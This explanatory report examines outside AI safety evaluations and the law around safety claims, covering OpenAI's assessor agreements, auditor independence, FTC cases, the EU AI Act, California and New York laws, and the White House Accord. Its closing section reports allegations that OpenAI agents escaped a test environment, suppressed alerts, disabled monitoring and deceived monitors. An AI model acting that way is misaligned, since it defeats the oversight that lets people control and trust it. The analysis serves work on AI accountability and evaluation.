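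The rule on conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo can't publish information from them unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can report it if Apollo can confirm this from the logs. Otherwise, OpenAI has to attest to the statement, which makes it a first-party declaration in a third party's report. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

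The rule has a fair purpose, since an employee may be mistaken and a rumour in an outside report would be hard to correct. But it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that only employees can provide. A disclosed refusal is more useful to readers when it is specific. They would learn something from a statement that OpenAI had declined to confirm whether a monitor was running, but very little from one saying only that it had declined to confirm some information.

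The other agreements have different aims:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, and will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. A further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still needs an agreed scope.
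- Transluce will follow its six-week review of alignment tests with one of about eight weeks in early 2027, if both sides go ahead. The second review would cover how OpenAI uses test results in deciding whether to release a model.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish some of them.

In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, Goodfire's work is mostly supplementation. It may make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less to rely on than the other three agreements do.

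### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics objected that this was far less than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessments were very narrow in scope and only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to the company's internal Slack, where they could have seen what staff tell each other. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and if anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

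Pre-approving interviewees could greatly reduce Apollo's chance of learning about a problem. Suppose ten of 200 relevant employees know about a problem and Apollo interviews 20. If Apollo chooses them at random, it has a 66 per cent chance of speaking to at least one of the ten. If the approved list leaves out all ten, even by accident, the chance is zero, however many approved employees Apollo interviews.

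Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also regarded the programme as a retreat from Altman's commitment. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. Balesni recalled asking colleagues why there was any negotiation after Altman's public promise, and getting no good answer. Balesni may hold a grievance against OpenAI, but outsiders can rarely get an account of what happened inside the company. Zvi welcomed the agreements as a first step and thought the four organisations were well chosen, but added that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

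OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to Boise State Public Radio, which carried NPR's article, the company also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for giving them statements about things they learn informally. This partly answers the objection about interviews, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant the requests. OpenAI did not explain in its reply why assessors can't read Slack.

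### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had already proposed a set of conditions, although it was not a formal standard. More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders had signed it two months earlier, in September. The signatories include staff of METR and Transluce, who signed in a personal capacity but whose employers benefit if developers accept the conditions. The table compares four of the five conditions with what the two companies have agreed.

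| Condition | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and no reward depends on their findings | METR takes no payment for this work | METR takes no payment for this work; Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI itself |
| Several organisations with different expertise take part | Only METR has employee-like access; SecureBio and Accenture have less | Four organisations, each with a limited subject |
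| Methods, access, findings and evidence are public, apart from limited redactions | No veto; redactions in set categories, which METR may criticise | Apollo will publish methods and limitations, but OpenAI may redact evidence; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Roughly matches the risk teams, without model architecture | Agreed scopes, approved staff and no Slack |

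Anthropic comes much closer to meeting the conditions on access, while OpenAI has engaged more organisations. Anthropic excludes model architecture, though the conditions allow an exception only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. In NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR promises that its report will describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work, as the transparency condition requires.

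The remaining condition is protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding after an unflattering report. An announcement can't demonstrate this protection, which matters only once an evaluator publishes something damaging. It also covers only evaluators, not the employees they depend on for candid information. According to Zvi, OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the firings were justified, their former colleagues may now say less to evaluators.

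The AI Evaluator Forum doesn't think embedded evaluation is enough by itself. It also wants greater public transparency and broader access for independent researchers, some of whom could check the embedded evaluators' conclusions.

### Who pays and who chooses

Credit-rating agencies show how evaluators can lose their independence without being told what to conclude. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them, and could switch agencies if they expected a better rating elsewhere. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. An AI developer that chooses its own auditor is in a similar position to those companies. If each of three auditors has an independent 30 per cent chance of passing an unsafe system, a developer that tries all three and publishes only the best result has a 66 per cent chance of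 getting a pass.

An evaluator that refuses payment avoids one source of pressure, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with developers because it needs them to grant access. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluation work, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have provided access and tokens (free use of their models). A company that dislikes one METR report can refuse to cooperate on the next. CNA reports that experts are concerned about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

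Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a market of licensed private regulators. Under their plan, the government sets the required outcomes and issues the licences, and each developer must buy oversight from a licensed firm. The firms compete on price and method, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcomes. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom and signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, has argued for independent verification organisations with government licences. Licensing would give a verifier something to lose by being lenient. But developers could still pick the most lenient licensed firm unless the government noticed the difference, which might take years to show if the harms are rare.

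Firms that sell audits have also called for accreditation rules, which would bring them customers and make it harder for cheaper competitors to enter the market. Such rules could still protect relying parties if they required accreditors to measure how well auditors find faults, which checking qualifications and paperwork alone would not show. An accreditor could give each firm a mix of sound systems and systems with known faults, without revealing which were which. A firm that misses 30 per cent of faulty systems would have a 17 per cent chance of catching all the faulty systems in a test with five, but only a 3 per cent chance in a test with ten.

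## What the law makes of an attestation

In the United States, the pharmacy chain can advertise its assistant as "red-teamed and safe" without anyone's approval. If the claim is unsupported, the consequences come mostly from consumer law that long predates AI. Newer laws in the EU and several US states require some AI developers to publish or file safety statements. These laws differ in whether anyone checks the statements and in how much a favourable result counts in court.

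### Advertising claims and the evidence behind them

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive advertising. Its 1984 policy statement requires companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before advertising them. If an advertisement mentions tests, the company must have tests that support the claim. For other factual claims, the evidence required depends on factors such as the type of product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting the evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A claim about medicine doses needs better evidence than one about recipes.

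In April 2025 the FTC applied this rule to Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, Workado said it had developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the underlying model worked well only on academic writing. In an independent test on general text, the tool was right 53 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

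The 98 per cent figure may have been accurate for academic writing. If so, the mistake was to apply a result from the test distribution Q to a different deployment distribution P. Even then, about 82 per cent of customers' text would have to be academic for the tool to be right 90 per cent of the time. In a settlement that became final in August 2025, Workado agreed not to make claims about how well its products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them.

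A few months earlier, the FTC settled a case against IntelliVision over its facial-recognition software. The FTC alleged that the company claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, when it had images of only about 100,000 people and had made the rest by altering those images. A tester who rewords 52 requests to get 520 prompts exaggerates the evidence similarly. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for its advertised claims that the software had no racial or gender bias and that a photograph could not fool it. The settlement requires IntelliVision to have competent and reliable testing before it makes claims about accuracy or bias. The company must also record how it tested, including how many images it used and how many different people they showed.

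Because both companies settled, no court examined the FTC's evidence, and the orders bind only those companies. The orders still show what the FTC expects of a numerical claim. The pharmacy's advertisement would probably not meet that standard, since customers would think someone had tested the assistant's answers about medicines. Adding "on 520 harmful requests" in small print might not help, because the FTC judges the overall impression an advertisement gives.

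A vague safety slogan is harder to challenge than a specific claim. "We put your safety first" contains no testable claim, and US courts treat such boasts as puffery. A company may therefore take a greater legal risk by advertising a harm rate than by advertising its good intentions, although only the harm rate is useful to a relying party.

### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a provider to sign an EU declaration of conformity before a high-risk AI system goes on sale. High-risk systems include programs that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The provider must first carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. By signing the declaration, the provider takes responsibility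 for the system's compliance. It must also put the CE mark on the system and keep the declaration for ten years.

For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider assesses the system itself. An outside assessor, called a notified body, must take part if the system uses biometrics and the provider has not fully applied the relevant standards, or if the safety law covering the product already requires one. The CE mark on a program that ranks job applicants is therefore normally a first-party declaration, although many buyers may assume that an official has inspected the program. An assistant that calculates doses for individual patients might count as a medical device and need a notified body. It is less clear how the law would treat the pharmacy's assistant, which answers general questions.

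The Act's requirements are broad, and European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill in the detail. Such a standard becomes a harmonised standard once the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system which follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, though they can rebut this presumption with evidence. A provider can comply without following the standard, but it must show how its own methods meet the requirements.

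The presumption is only that the system complies with the Act, which is a narrower claim than saying it is safe. Following a standard for record-keeping, for example, does not show that the system is accurate. The Act also sets no maximum failure rate. It requires the provider to test against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance, which gives Kaur the criteria missing from most laboratories' reports. But the provider chooses the threshold, whereas a public authority would choose it under Levy and Perl's certificate.

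If a provider trained and tested its system on data that reflect the geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting of its intended use, authorities also presume that the provider has met the Act's requirement to take that setting into account. This rewards providers for testing on the right population, but the presumption covers only that requirement, and someone still has to establish that the data reflect the setting.

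Under the Act, a national authority that finds that a compliant high-risk system still presents a risk to health or safety can order the provider to remove the risk or withdraw the system. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Certificates from notified bodies last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system, so for a system its developer updates often, the rule on modifications matters far more than the expiry date.

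None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed a delay largely because the standards were not ready. Until then, a vendor that calls its hiring software "AI Act compliant" is describing preparation for a high-risk assessment that the law does not yet require.

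### The Model Report

Separate rules cover the general-purpose models that systems like the pharmacy's assistant are built on. The Act requires developers of the most capable ones, which it calls models with systemic risk, to evaluate them, test them adversarially and reduce the risks they find. Developers can show how they meet these requirements by following the Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

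The Code's safety chapter requires a Model Report for each such model. The developer must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate the explanation. It must also say how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision, and include any reports from independent evaluators or explain why there are none. The Model Report is close to a safety case, and Staufer and colleagues found no statement of invalidating conditions in any of the 20 reports they examined.

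The developer must also provide at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that others can interpret the results. Five samples are enough to expose a badly broken test. If the scorer misjudged half of the outputs, the chance that the five would include at least one error is 97 per cent. If it misjudged one in ten, the chance is 41 per cent. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for more.

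The developer sends the report to the AI Office, in most cases by the time the model reaches the market. The AI Office normally receives it unredacted, and the public gets at most a summary. The developer must update the report when it has reason to think the justification no longer holds, and usually at least every six months for its most capable models.

The AI Office receives the report but does not issue a pass or a licence for the model. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and it does not give these developers the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards would. A customer told that a model "complies with the Code" knows that the developer has made a reasoned case to a regulator, but not whether the regulator found it convincing.

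### State transparency laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes more of the developer's statement public. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used to train them, and has stricter rules for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework on how they manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. The report must also state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

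No official approves the report before release, and SB 53 sets no pass mark. The law does forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they have followed their own frameworks. The state can therefore judge a large developer's later statements against the framework it wrote, which might lead a cautious developer to promise less.

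The prohibition does not apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. This exception would probably protect a developer that ran a sound test and missed a rare failure by chance. A developer that ran the same test three times and reported only the run that found no failures would find it much harder to claim good faith.

"Catastrophic" covers only certain kinds of incident, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A transparency report from the pharmacy's supplier may therefore be accurate and contain nothing about medicine doses.

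New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to follow California's law more closely. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. An annual audit can establish whether a developer followed its procedures throughout the year, if the developer kept records. It is less suited to certifying the models themselves, because a supplier that updates its model every two weeks will deploy about 26 versions between audits.

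### What a false statement can cost

The maximum penalties differ by orders of magnitude.

| Law | Conduct | Who can act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US FTC Act | Breaking an order about advertising claims | FTC | $53,088 per violation (2025 rate) |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Declaring conformity for a system that does not meet the requirements | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
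| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Giving authorities misleading information in reply to a request | National authorities | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Breaching the Act's duties, or misleading the Commission in reply to a request | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
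| New York RAISE Act | Violating the Act, including its ban on false statements | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For large companies, EU fines are capped at the higher of the two amounts. A developer with worldwide turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. California's maximum for one violation is less than a thousandth of that, and such a company might take in that much revenue in about a quarter of an hour. The larger deterrent in California may be the public finding that the company misled people.

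The EU can also take a product off the market. That would protect the pharmacy's customers better than a fine or a court order against future advertising, since neither stops the assistant from giving wrong doses.

### Certificates and liability

Under an early version of California's SB 813, a safety certificate could have defeated a lawsuit by a customer who took a dangerous dose the assistant recommended. The bill, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed private organisations that would certify AI models and applications. Under the March 2025 text, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification at the time of an injury would have been a defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except one for intentional misconduct.

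The committee's analysis objected that immunity reduces the incentive to be careful and makes injured people bear losses they did not cause. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. The attorney general would have chosen the certifiers but could not have modified their plans, and the certifiers would have audited their own independence from the industry.

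Legislators then weakened the protection. In an earlier version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), certification created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The version the governor signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither the defence nor the presumption. Under that text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI.

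| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit | Position of the injured customer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | Loses even if the developer was careless |
| Later amendment | Court presumes that the developer took reasonable care | Needs evidence of carelessness strong enough to overturn the presumption |
| Signed law | Court may consider the audit along with other evidence | Can win despite a favourable audit |

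The signed version fits the evidence best. In the earlier example, a shallow audit finds a hidden failure 20 per cent of the time, so four out of five developers with such a failure would have been certified. The first version would have made all four immune. A court that merely considers the audit can ask how deep it was, which system the auditors tested and whether its scope covered the failure that injured the customer.

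An advantage of the earlier approach was that protection from lawsuits would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for an audit, which SB 813 doesn't require. Without that protection, an audit may bring a developer more risk than benefit, because an unfavourable one could be relevant in court too.

The final law is also less ambitious than its publicity suggests. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments of AI's potential safety risks. The law itself requires a state agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant has technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must also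 have procedures for deciding whether to suspend or terminate a designation, including for material misrepresentations in audit reports.

According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a July 2026 version of the bill would have included two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with California law and one for systems that substantially exceeded it. The signed law has no such grades, and the agency must state prominently on its website that publishing criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system. An IVO's annual report to the state must summarise its methods and disclose changes in its funding, but need not include any audit results. Designation is therefore a judgement about the assessor, and a vendor that advertised its product as "approved by California" based on an IVO's report would be making a false claim.

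Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Registration shows that an auditor has accepted certain rules, but not how often it misses faults. SB 813 also defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor could complete one without prompting the model.

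Publishing the documents that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require doesn't give a developer immunity. Under ordinary US negligence law, complying with a regulation is evidence of care but seldom a complete defence, so undergoing mandatory audits, such as those required in Illinois, doesn't protect a developer by itself either.

A new EU directive on product liability, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If an injured person shows that a product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court must presume that the product was defective. But a product that met every requirement is not presumed to be sound. The CE mark and the presumption of conformity help a provider in dealings with regulators, but an injured customer can still win compensation.

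### The White House Accord

At the national level, the US government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The accord has four layers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*: companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

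The outside auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what is intended, so if it designs a monitor to catch half of all dangerous actions and the monitor does so, the auditor can give a favourable report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, so favourable reports on two companies may not mean the same thing.

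CNA (2026) reported that the administration and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

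The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. They can use the time to learn how each company works, but an accountant asked for an assurance report in early January would first need to know which criteria to apply. A company can meet the milestone by announcing in January that it has an external auditor, even if the auditor has not examined anything.

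Companies also have some freedom in deciding who counts as an auditor or evaluator. According to ITPro, OpenAI said its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire support its commitments under the Accord. Some of that work, such as Apollo's assessment of whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect covert misbehaviour, fits the Accord's third layer well. Goodfire's research doesn't, because it won't assess whether OpenAI's controls work.

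A company that breaks the Accord faces no penalty under it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The text of the Accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* mentions a bill in the US legislature that would require the developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits.

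What companies say about the Accord could still have legal consequences. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the commitments should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended, which encourages the public to rely on them. If a company advertised that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could treat that like any other false claim, even though hiring the auditor was voluntary.

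### California's suit against OpenAI

A California lawsuit may show how far consumer law applies to a developer's statements about its own testing. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. The suit claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance.

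The state's first claim alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its model development and testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta says that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and with constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI developed models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior".

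No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports since July and strengthened its safeguards. That may affect what a court should order now, but it doesn't settle whether the earlier assurances were accurate.

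Disproving the two assurances would also take different evidence. "Constant oversight" is a claim without exceptions, so one well-documented period when nobody was watching would disprove it. "Strict controls" is vaguer. An agent's escape shows that the controls failed at least once, but OpenAI could argue that strict controls can still fail. According to International Business Times UK, the complaint states that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Those reports would help the state's case, but what they imply about the controls depends partly on how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each incident was.

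The state may find the first claim easier to prove than a claim under SB 53. California courts have generally held that a business practice is fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, whether or not the company meant to deceive anyone. SB 53, by contrast, excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law also applies to statements about risks far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophe.

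The state is asking for court orders on how OpenAI tests its models, for the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total would depend heavily on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. California courts have sometimes instead counted one violation for each person who received a misleading statement. With a million recipients, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

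Other states have focused on what companies tell users about the finished product. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's Office says its complaint accuses them of "falsely assuring users it was safe". Test results for the released version of ChatGPT would be relevant evidence in that case, but much less useful against California's claim, which concerns how OpenAI supervised its tests.

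The California suit may also convince developers' lawyers that it is safer to publish less, because Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Laws that require incident reports reduce that temptation, because withholding a report then carries legal risk too. But these laws cover only the more serious incidents, and developers still choose whether to publish most of what their tests reveal.
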